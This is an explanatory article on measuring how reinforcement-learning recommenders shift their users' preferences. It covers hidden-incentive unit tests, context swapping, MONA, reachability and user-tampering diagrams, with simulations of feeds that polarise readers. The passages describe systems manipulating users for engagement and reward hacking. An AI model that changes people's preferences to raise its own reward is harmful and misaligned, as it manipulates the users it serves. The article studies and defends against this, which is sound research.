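# Measuring unwanted influence of reinforcement-learning recommender systems on their users

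## What it means to measure a recommender's influence on its users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, such as videos, songs, news stories or advertisements. Most recommenders learn from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations, and they are usually trained to increase engagement, meaning observable responses such as clicks, likes and viewing time. What people see affects what they later like, believe and do, so recommenders have some influence on their users. One worry is that a recommender trained to increase engagement over a long period could get more of it by changing its users' preferences than by serving the ones they already have. To detect this and train systems to avoid it, designers need a measure that rises when a system changes its users in harmful ways. Such a measure is hard to construct because nobody can observe preferences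 directly, people change for many reasons, and opinions differ on which changes are harmful.

### Recommendation as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of many actions which ones bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. To apply it to recommendation, a designer first defines the state, usually the history of items shown to the user and the user's responses. The action is the slate, the list of items the system shows next, which in many feeds contains only one item. The designer's formula turns the user's response into a reward. The horizon is how far ahead rewards count. The policy is the rule that maps a state to the next slate, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward.

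Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, write this out for a music feed. The state is the user's listening history, including tracks the user searched for. The action is one track from the catalogue. The reward is 1 for a like plus a tenth of the fraction of the track played, so it lies between 0 and 1.1. Rewards later in the session count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step:

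$$R = r_0 + 0.9\,r_1 + 0.81\,r_2 + \dots$$

A like ten tracks from now therefore adds about 0.35 to the total, compared with 1 for a like on the current track. With a factor of 0, the policy would be myopic, meaning it would be trained only for the next response. As the factor approaches 1, the policy's horizon lengthens.

A policy trained over a long horizon can gain reward by changing its users' preferences in a way that a short-horizon policy can't. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as a list $x$ of the same length. The item's value to the user is $u_t^T x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. They point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the catalogue holds more content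 for them, or because a strong taste for one kind of content brings more engagement than a neutral one. If slates can move users towards the easier preferences, doing so can increase the later rewards that a long-horizon policy counts.

Suppose a user has preferences (1, 0) over gardening and football, meaning full interest in gardening and none in football. The catalogue has only weak gardening videos, (0.5, 0), and strong football videos, (0, 1). A gardening video is worth 0.5 to her and a football video is worth 0. Suppose also that three football videos in a row would shift her preferences to (0.6, 0.8). This vector has the same length as (1, 0), so her interests would have changed direction without growing stronger overall. From then on, a football video would be worth 0.8 to her.

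If reward equals value, a myopic policy shows gardening at every step and earns 5 over ten steps. A policy that opens with football earns nothing for three steps and 0.8 for each of the remaining seven, for a total of 5.6. The two policies tie at eight steps, and the football policy earns more at any longer horizon. The numbers are invented, and real users' preferences don't change after exactly three videos. But the same incentive arises whenever slates can move preferences and the later gain in engagement exceeds the engagement lost in moving them, even if no designer wants the shift.

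Myopic training removes this incentive, but myopic systems can still influence users. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which such systems did so in systematically undesirable ways. In their own simulation, a policy trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards one spot, and a myopic policy did the same to a lesser degree. So a measure of influence has to apply to any policy, however it was trained.

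### Where deployed recommenders use it

Some commercial recommenders use reinforcement learning, but fewer of them optimize over long horizons than the label suggests. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, calls the deployment of reinforcement learning at web scale "scarce". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) likewise finds that field applications are rare outside games, robotics and language models, and that few of them are well documented.

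RecoMind comes close to the textbook case. Its state combines a numerical summary of the user's interests with the latest recommended items and the user's responses to them, and an episode ends when the user leaves. It estimates cumulative reward over the session, whereas the model it replaced predicted the immediate response. In a live test on a video platform, the number of videos that users watched for more than ten seconds rose by 15.81 percent. RecoMind was trained in a simulator built from the older model, with the summary of the user's interests fixed for the whole session. Anything a policy trained this way learns about influencing users therefore comes from predicted responses within a single session.

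Rawat's best-documented case is an older YouTube system, published in 2019, that nominated candidate videos for a separate ranking model and counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. One correction to its training raised watch time by 0.85 percent. Rawat notes that the YouTube experiments never isolated the contribution of the sequential part. They give no evidence about whether the system gained by changing its users.

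The largest recent deployments are at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of a recommender tuned by reinforcement learning on two feeds with 400 million daily users. With an added selection step, it raised time spent in the app by 0.54 and 1.24 percent. By the time of the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the system served a quarter of total traffic, and its engineers had built a reward from playing time. A video earns +1 if the user watched it for long compared with videos of similar length in their history, −1 if they pressed "dislike", and otherwise 0, so each reward concerns only one video. Matveev and colleagues argue that the original training of OneRec, and of a similar system called OxygenREC, aligns the policy with a reward model rather than optimising long-term reward. Their own session-level method has so far been tested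 only offline. Research on the newest type of recommender, which generates an item's identifier token by token, has the same short horizon. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train the choice of the next item on rewards from a frozen teacher model.

Recommenders can also pursue long-term goals without reinforcement learning. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) presents one way to do this, which is to find behaviour within a session that predicts whether people will come back, then reward ordinary models for producing it. The company uses the method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. An incentive to shift preferences comes from what the reward counts, so rewarding early signals of retention may create a weaker form of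 that incentive in systems that don't use reinforcement learning.

### What engagement leaves out

Changing a recommender's reward changes what its users get. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes how Pinterest's engineers tested reward formulas for a system that tunes the ranking of advertisements. A formula that counted only revenue, and left out an estimate of value to the user, raised revenue, generally at the expense of user engagement.

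An engagement reward omits preference change in the same way. Carroll and colleagues call standard engagement metrics "preference-change-agnostic" because a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, provided the user stayed engaged. In the gardening example, the policy that shifts the user's preferences scores higher on engagement, 5.6 to 5. Each football video after the third scores 0.8 because the calculation uses the preferences she has by then, although it would score 0 by the preferences she began with. Which valuation should count is debatable, but engagement data reflect only the later one, so collecting more of them would not reveal the gap between the two.

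Her clicks are also ambiguous evidence of a change in taste. Suppose the log shows that a user ignored three football videos and then began watching others. The feed may have given her the taste. She may also have always liked football and found the first three videos poor, or a friend may have taken her to a match that week. Recommenders exist partly to help people discover things they will like, and such a discovery can leave the same trace in the log as an induced change of taste.

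### Influence, induced shifts and manipulation

Several terms in this literature are easy to confuse. *Influence* covers any effect of a policy on its users, including on their behaviour, mood and beliefs. Carroll and colleagues assume that every policy has some influence on preferences. A *preference shift* is a change over time in what a user values, whatever the cause.

An *induced shift* is the part of a preference shift that the policy causes. Suppose the gardener's daughter joins a football team, and without the feed the gardener's preferences would have drifted from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6). With the feed, they move from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). That whole move is a preference shift, but only the difference between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) is induced. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so any estimate of an induced shift depends on a baseline, a course of preferences assumed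 or modelled for comparison.

Whether the induced shift is *unwanted* depends on who is judging. The gardener may be delighted with football while a regulator objects to how she came to like it, and people disagree about whose judgment should prevail. A distance between two lists of numbers can at best measure the size of the shift, not whether it is unwanted.

Calling influence *manipulation* is a stronger charge. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained over long horizons have an incentive to manipulate users, because certain shifts in users' preferences bring in more reward. On this account, a feed that turns the gardener towards football could be called manipulative if training rewarded it for the shift, but not if the shift was an accident. Her preferences could end up the same either way, so evidence of manipulation has to include both the size of the shift and something about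 the training, such as whether the shift grows with the horizon. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### A recipe for causal measures

"Induced" is a causal word, so a measure of induced shifts has to compare what happens under one policy with what would happen under another. Common statistics about recommenders, such as the diversity or average popularity of the recommended items, only describe data from the existing system. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a general recipe for defining causal measures. The auditor specifies an intervention (what to change), an outcome (what to observe) and a function that turns the outcome, which is partly random, into a single number.

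The probability of an outcome under an intervention is written as $P(\text{outcome} \mid do(\text{intervention}))$, where "do" marks something the auditor sets rather than observes. If $A$ stands for the recommendations and $O$ for the user's ratings, $P(O \mid do(A))$ describes how the ratings respond to a change in the recommendations. Reversing the roles gives $P(A \mid do(O))$, which describes how the recommendations respond to a change in the ratings. An auditor can also intervene on other people's data and observe what happens to one user.

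For preference change, the natural intervention is to replace one policy with another. The outcome is the user's preferences some number of steps later, and the function might be their average distance from a baseline. The result can't be interpreted if any of these three is vague. For example, to interpret "This feed shifts preferences by 0.3", a reader needs to know what the alternative feed was, when the preferences were estimated, and what baseline the distance is measured from.

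The recipe is easier to apply to preferences than Sharma and colleagues' causal diagram is. Their diagram gives each user one "true preference", fixed at the start. Later ratings depend on that preference, on the user's history and possibly on other users' feedback, so a change in taste can appear only as a change in ratings. Measuring the change in taste itself requires a separate variable for current preferences, like Carroll and colleagues' $u_t$.

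### Reachability measures control over the feed

The measure that Sharma and colleagues develop most fully concerns a different worry, that users cannot steer what they see. Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, introduced the idea of reachability: can a user, by changing his or her own ratings, get a given item recommended? Curmei and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, adapted it to systems that choose items partly at random. In the notation of Sharma and colleagues, the reachability of item $j$ is

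$$\max_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[P\big(A_{t+1}=j \mid do(O_t=f(A_t))\big)\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is what the system shows at step $t$, $O_t$ is the user's ratings of it, and $f$ is any rule by which the user might rate. The auditor searches for the rule that makes item $j$ most likely to appear next. The intervention is the user's feedback, the outcome is the next recommendation, and the function is the highest achievable probability that item $j$ is recommended. As Curmei and colleagues stress, this requires only a list of what the interface lets users do, not a model of how they behave.

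Sharma and colleagues extend the calculation over several steps. In the forward-looking version, the user controls $k$ successive ratings and the system reacts to each. The backward-looking version edits the user's ratings of the last $k$ items they actually saw and retrains the system on the edited history. A related measure, stability, measures how much one user's recommendations can change when *another* user changes their own ratings.

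They tested these measures on a public set of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. Five steps of control gave users more reachability than one step did, and also gave strangers more power to disturb a user's recommendations. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, offered more reachability and less stability than a recurrent neural network. The paper contradicts itself on the effect of randomness. Its results section reports far larger gains in reachability when recommendations are less random, with some probabilities rising about a thousandfold, but its conclusion attributes greater reachability to greater randomness. Anyone who wants to base design advice on that comparison should rerun it first.

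The reachability formula does not include preferences, and its search over $f$ includes ratings that the user would never want to give. Reachability could therefore be perfect for the gardener after her shift. If a few high ratings would bring gardening back into her feed, she has full control over it by this measure, even though she does not give those ratings because she now prefers football. A feed could also prevent her from ever reaching football, whatever she does, and leave her preferences at (1, 0).

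The gap also affects how to interpret the measure's results. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a user whose feed is full of cat videos. They conclude that the narrow feed doesn't violate the user's agency if rating the videos poorly would have led to a more varied feed. That is reasonable for control over recommendations. But if the feed produced the user's taste for cat videos, the user's failure to rate them poorly is part of what an influence measure should examine.

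### Four questions to ask of an influence measure

Evaluating any proposed measure requires asking whether it tracks the influence it is meant to track, whether it distinguishes between policies, whether a platform can compute it from data it has, and whether it remains valid once designers train a system against it.

A metric can look sensible and still miss part of what it is meant to measure. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) applies measurement theory to metrics of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to push items that are already popular. One of its tests is whether a metric captures every facet of the concept behind it. One existing metric sorts items into low, medium and high popularity and computes a symmetric distance between a user's history and the recommendations. It can give the same score to a user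 who gets too many hits and a user who gets too few, and it ignores differences within a popularity band. Plain distances between preferences also ignore the direction of a change. The distance from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) equals the distance back, so a feed that drew the gardener into football would get the same score as a feed that later returned her to gardening.

That is a failure to tell two policies apart, and other such failures are harder to notice. If most of the change in users' preferences comes from outside the platform, a measure of total change may give nearly the same figure for every policy. A score may also vary for the wrong reason. In the film tests, the reachability scores changed a great deal with a setting that controls only how randomly the system draws its recommendations. A measure used to choose between policies needs to rank them correctly on the same users.

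Platforms log slates and responses but not preferences, so researchers have to infer preferences through a choice model, an assumed rule for how people with given preferences pick from a slate. The logs also come from policies that have already run, whereas the designer usually wants to know about a new one. A standard remedy, which Matveev and colleagues use for rewards, is to weight each logged sequence by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to produce it. These ratios multiply at every step, so if the new policy is twice as likely to show each of ten logged items, that sequence counts 1,024 times. Estimates therefore become very noisy over long sequences, which are the ones that matter if tastes change slowly. Weighting also cannot recover the outcome of an item that the old policy never showed, as Rawat observes. The main alternative is a user model, trained on past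 interactions to predict how people would respond to slates they have not seen, but its errors become errors in the measure.

Those errors matter most when the measure is used as a penalty in training. Training searches for policies with high scores, and it will find some that score well only because the measure is wrong. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* describes an earlier reward model as susceptible to this "reward hacking" and gives that as a reason for using direct user feedback instead. Direct feedback cannot replace an influence measure in the same way, because users do not tell the platform when their preferences change. A policy penalised for changing the gardener's predicted preferences could learn to show her slates that change her actual preferences without the predictor detecting it.

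## Measuring drift from where users started

The simplest baseline for measuring a preference shift is the user's starting point. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, used it to measure how far a simulated news site moved its readers. The measurements were part of a larger argument that small changes to the training procedure can bring back the incentive that myopic training is supposed to remove. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to detect when this happens. An earlier version of the paper appeared at a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning as *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

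### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

If a designer judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks, accuracy can rise because the recommender gets better at predicting or because its readers become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second route *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm's own outputs cause. A crash predictor trained on summer data meets a distributional shift when snow falls, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow. The term doesn't imply harm, since a good collision warning also causes an auto-induced shift when it makes collisions rarer, as intended.

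An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. If some readers of a news site are harder to predict than others, an incentive to drive those readers away is present. A learner whose training ignores which readers return may behave as if this incentive were absent. A second procedure that compares several such learners and keeps the most accurate could reveal it. Even then, the learners might not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

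This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A recommender that hasn't shifted its users may have no revealed incentive to do so, or it may have had too little data to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore looked for environments so simple that any learner should find the incentive if it is revealed. They call these "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

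### A worse guess that makes the next round easier

In the first test the learner guesses two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, in every round. It receives no inputs. The numbers come from normal distributions centred on zero:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1)$$

The score is the squared error, so the best guess in any single round is (0, 0). The hidden state $s$ is 0 in the next round if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for $y_2$, and 1 otherwise. When $s$ is 0, $y_1$ is exactly zero, which makes it trivial to predict.

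A guess of $g$ for $y_2$ has an expected squared error of $1 + g^2$, so guessing just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the error in the current round, but it removes $\sigma^2$ from the error in the next. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, an honest learner has an expected error of 2 per round, and a learner that always guesses slightly above 0.5 has an expected error of about 1.25. The second learner predicts $y_2$ worse than it could, but its total error is lower because its guesses make $y_1$ easier to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it lowers its error this way.

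Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guesses to reduce the current error, almost never failed the test. Learners often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training with large populations. This method, from Jaderberg and colleagues' *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), trains many learners side by side. After each interval, a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners only by their error on the last step of each interval. A learner that had been guessing above 0.5 tended to have an easy $y_1$ on that step, so it ranked well and the procedure copied it.

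### A game against one's own last move

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move, which gives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

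In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it moves the agent to the upper row for the next round, where every reward is 1 lower. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Since the test is for myopia, an agent passes by defecting. Cooperating means giving up reward now for a better state later, as a recommender might do by showing a user unwelcome football videos to turn them into a football fan.

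The basic learner was REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when reward follows it. With a discount factor of 0, so that later rewards didn't count, it learned to defect. Under population-based training, agents often cooperated, and did so more when the population was larger and the interval shorter. Selection over many steps can favour behaviour that earns more reward over those steps, which explains some of this cooperation. But agents also cooperated with an interval of one step, when selection was based on only a single reward.

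Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the procedure replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round the copy also earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the first defector earns −1/2 for defecting twice in a row. A round later both defectors earn −1/2, the cooperators still earn 0, and the procedure starts replacing defectors with cooperators. It does this without looking ahead, because cooperating agents have usually cooperated before and so usually have the higher payoffs that follow cooperation when the procedure ranks them.

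To separate the two explanations, Krueger and colleagues ran two more experiments. In the first, they replaced population-based selection with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised the summed reward over an interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer time horizon is enough to produce cooperation. The second experiment had no outer layer and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent again gave no weight to the future, and it acted at random one time in ten.

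If the agent encountered both rows of the table equally often, it would defect, because defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But its own past actions determine which row it encounters. An agent that mostly cooperates does most of its cooperating in the lower row, where the reward is 0. If it starts defecting repeatedly, it soon does most of its defecting in the upper row, where the reward is −1/2, and it switches back. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent went on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, with its reward estimates for both actions close to −0.07. Persistent cooperation also occurred in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

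The Q-learning result is weaker than "3 of 5" suggests. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, 10 agents cooperated. They did so only because Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one invented memory of being punished for defecting and set its first state to "cooperated". Without this unusual start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner with a discount factor of 0 can act as if the future counted, but it gives little evidence of how often that would happen.

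### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the better state to the next learner. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection, so cooperating helps a rival and lowers the cooperator's own rank.

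Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and none of the Q-learning agents settled into cooperation. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping assumes that the copies stay similar and don't affect one another, which is easy to arrange in a game with two states.

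### How far myopia can be trusted

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses both the Q-learning and the population results as evidence that training can reward effects beyond the intended episode, which is the stretch of activity over which the designers meant rewards to count. Whether the population results apply to recommenders depends on whether anything in ordinary engineering resembles population-based training. The unit tests used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and failures occurred only in large ones. Jaderberg and colleagues used 30 to 80 in their own applications, so the larger test populations were beyond normal practice even for teams that use the method.

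Most companies run a looser kind of outer loop, however. The forum post *non myopia stories* points out that engineers run one when they tune a system's settings and keep the best result. It says this selection may be too weak to matter and should be tested. The same reasoning applies to live tests of recommenders, where a company might reward its recommender one video at a time and then release whichever version raised time in the app most over several weeks. Each version keeps its own group of users throughout such a test, the opposite of context swapping, so a version that made its users easier to engage would get the credit. However, a company compares few versions and does so rarely, whereas the unit tests failed most with many learners and frequent selection. The unit tests don't show which effect is larger.

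Later work has tried to train agents myopically without losing the benefits of foresight. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent only on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's judgment of how useful that step looks for the future. One of their experiments resembles the first unit test. A language model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good ones.

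Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the method removes the incentive for plans that need several steps but does nothing about a single bad action that earns high reward. For a recommender, that would include showing a video that gets clicks today and also happens to change the user's tastes. They also found that the multi-step problem can return when the overseer's approval depends on what actually happened after the action. This could matter for recommenders that are rewarded for early signs of retention, like Pinterest's. If the company keeps refitting its retention model to the results of the recommender's own choices, the reward starts to reflect long-term effects that no person has approved. Myopic agents may also miss good strategies that their overseers don't foresee, and in early 2025 the researchers did not recommend the method for existing systems.

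### The news simulation and its two measures

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article to see whether the same training methods would shift an audience. At each step the simulation picks a reader, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses the top article, the reader clicks on an article according to their interests, and the network trains on those clicks.

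Each recommendation raises the reader type's loyalty in proportion to its interest in the top article. It also raises the type's interest in that article's topic by 0.003, whether or not the reader clicked, and the simulation then rescales the interests to a total length of 1. The gardener, with interests (1, 0) in gardening and football, would reach (0.6, 0.8) after about 370 football articles in a row. The researchers built this drift into the environment, so the experiment tests only whether some training methods produce more of it.

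They measured changes in interests by *cosine distance*, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$:

$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u^T v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. For the gardener, $u^T v$ is $1 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.6$ and both lengths are 1, so she has drifted by 0.4. Cosine distance ignores the strength of interests, so a user whose interests went from (1, 0) to (3, 0) would score 0 despite having become three times as keen on gardening. This doesn't matter in the simulation, where the interest vector always has length 1, but real interests can grow stronger.

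The second measure concerns who uses the site. It is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the current mix of reader types, $p_t$, and the initial mix, $p_1$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_1) = \sum_x p_t(x)\, \ln \frac{p_t(x)}{p_1(x)}$$

If a site starts with half gardeners and half football fans and ends with 80 percent gardeners, the divergence is $0.8 \ln 1.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.19$. Putting the initial mix first in the formula gives 0.22 for the same change. In the simulation, the audience usually collapsed to a single reader type within a few hundred steps. With ten equally common types at the start, that collapse gives a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The divergence can rise without any individual changing, because it also rises when football fans leave, so it measures a site's effect on its membership and does not measure preferences.

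Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based selection, using the same random seeds for both. Selection picked the most accurate learners every 10 steps. With selection, accuracy improved faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. The pattern held for other settings as long as the initial mix was roughly even and loyalty changed faster than interests.

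A more accurate recommender might cause more drift just by being accurate, so the paper also compares learners at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with less drift than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy, and with more drift above it. The paper takes this to mean that only strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison is suggestive, but accuracy is partly a result of drift, since readers with narrower interests are easier to predict. Two equally accurate learners may therefore differ in skill and in how predictable their readers happened to be.

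Context swapping did not work in the simulation. With population-based selection it made no significant difference to drift, and without selection it mostly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the site grow too different for a learner to move between them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping slowed the drift at first, because it slowed learning. Later, swapping improved accuracy and ended in more drift than training without it.

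In their simulation, even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. When they used causal diagrams to remove the incentive to change preferences, drift slowed but continued. The simulated readers like whatever they see a little more each time, so an accurate recommender that keeps showing them their favourite topics shifts their preferences whatever its incentives. A drift score above zero is therefore not evidence that a system gains from changing its users. Comparing drift between two training methods on the same simulated readers gives better evidence, and Krueger and colleagues used the measure this way.

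### What distance from the start counts

Outside a simulation, distance from the start also includes changes that the recommender did not cause. If the gardener's interests would have moved to (0.8, 0.6) without any feed, because of her daughter's football team, then a feed with no influence gets a drift score of 0.2. If the feed takes her to (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.4, although the cosine distance between where she is and where she would have been is only 0.04. The score can also understate the feed's influence. A feed that shows her only gardening and keeps her at (1, 0) scores 0, even though it has prevented the change her daughter's team would have caused.

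That last case becomes a serious problem once designers train a system to lower the score. In the simulation, a policy that shows a pure gardener only gardening articles causes no drift, so a penalty on distance from the start would favour a very narrow feed for her. Krueger and colleagues, who did not propose such a penalty, wrote that having no incentive to change people's preferences differs from having an incentive to preserve them. They considered the first often preferable, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. Carroll and colleagues later used distance from initial preferences as one term of a training penalty.

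*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) still measures from the starting point, treating substantial departures from users' "innate preferences" as the undesired effect. Users in its model sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their preferences from changing much. This behavior gives some support for the baseline, at least for people who resist in this way, because they are trying to stay near it themselves. It also makes a low drift score harder to interpret, since a feed that pushes hard against users who resist could show as little drift as one that doesn't push.

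To measure drift, a platform would first have to choose a starting date. By the time it has enough data to estimate someone's tastes, its own recommendations have helped to produce that data, and a long-standing user's "initial" preferences may reflect years of earlier influence. The platform would then have to infer tastes from behaviour, which can change even when tastes don't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75 percent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The paper attributes this to strong existing demand for the promoted content, which the campaign revealed and the recommender updated its policy to meet. If so, a drift score based on viewing records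 could indicate a large change of taste in people who had always wanted those videos.

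## Comparing the system with one that cannot change its users

We can test whether a feed gained from changing its users, which distance from the starting point doesn't show, by considering how the same system would behave if its recommendations had no effect on what people want. If it would behave differently, its effect on preferences is part of the reason for what it does. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) use this comparison to define manipulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) build it into training with path-specific objectives, which reward a system as if it had no effect on preferences. Both proposals start from a causal diagram.

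### Drawing the recommendation problem

A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. If the second node is a decision, the agent can see the first when it chooses.

Evans and Kasirzadeh begin with three nodes at each step $x$. The state $S_x$ is the record of recent recommendations and clicks. The decision $A_x$ is the next recommendation. An arrow runs from $S_x$ to $A_x$ because the agent sees the record before choosing. The next record, $S_{x+1}$, depends on the old record and the recommendation. The reward $R_x$ depends on both records, since comparing them shows whether the user clicked.

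This diagram also needs a node for the user's preferences, opinions and interests, which the agent can't see. Evans and Kasirzadeh call these $\theta_x$. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An arrow runs from $\theta_x$ to $S_{x+1}$, because preferences affect clicks. Another runs from $A_x$ to $\theta_{x+1}$, because what people read affects what they want later. Evans and Kasirzadeh claim that this second effect exists, but don't claim to know its size or direction.

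Recommendations can now lead to reward by two kinds of route:

$$A_x \to S_{x+1} \to R_x$$

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

On the upper route, the system shows the user something they already like, such as a gardening video for the gardener, and the user clicks. On the lower route, the recommendation changes the user's preferences in a way that makes a later click more likely, as when the system shows the gardener three unwelcome football videos to make her a fan. The lower route ends at the next step's reward, so a myopic agent, which counts only $R_x$, has no incentive to use it.

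*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the kind of incentive that the lower route creates, an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent that acts as well as it can has this incentive over a variable if its expected reward would change when the variable took the value it would have had under some other action, with everything else changing only as a consequence of that variable. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. The lower route is such a chain through preferences, so the diagram allows an incentive to control them.

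### Learnable and exploited tampering

A control incentive doesn't specify a direction. Evans and Kasirzadeh say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to influence a variable in a certain way if it has a control incentive over the variable and that particular influence raises its expected reward. They then define two terms, much as Krueger and colleagues separate an incentive that exists from one that a learner pursues:

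- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's preferences at one or more steps.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from $\pi'$. Here $\pi'$ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences.

The second definition tests whether the trained policy changes when the arrow from $A_x$ to $\theta_{x+1}$ is removed. This test is attractive because it needs no scale for preferences and no judgment about which preferences are good, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

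Evans and Kasirzadeh argue from the diagram that tampering is necessarily learnable for any recommender that plans ahead and whose reward depends on engagement. They say a designer could prevent it only by giving up long-term planning or by making the reward independent of engagement, and they consider it implausible that a commercial platform would do the latter. Their own simulation can be used to test the first claim.

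### A feed that polarises simulated readers

In the simulation, an agent recommends 30 political articles in a row to one reader, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Three probabilities describe the reader, one for clicking on an article from each type of source. A "strong left" reader starts at (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), a "moderate left" reader at (0.3, 0.25, 0.1) and a centrist at (0.2, 0.4, 0.2). Two right-wing readers mirror the left-wing ones.

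When the agent shows a left-wing reader a right-wing article, the reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing readers who are shown a left-wing article become more likely to click on right-wing articles in the same way. Readers change in no other way, so centrists never change. Evans and Kasirzadeh based this rule loosely on a study by Bail and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*.

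The agent receives a reward of 1 for each click and sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the reader clicked. It learns by Q-learning with a table of values instead of a neural network, and its discount factor is 0.999, so later clicks count almost as much as immediate ones. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose this method because it provably converges towards the best policy, while the neural versions used in industry have no such guarantee. The experiment therefore shows what an ideal learner would do in this small environment.

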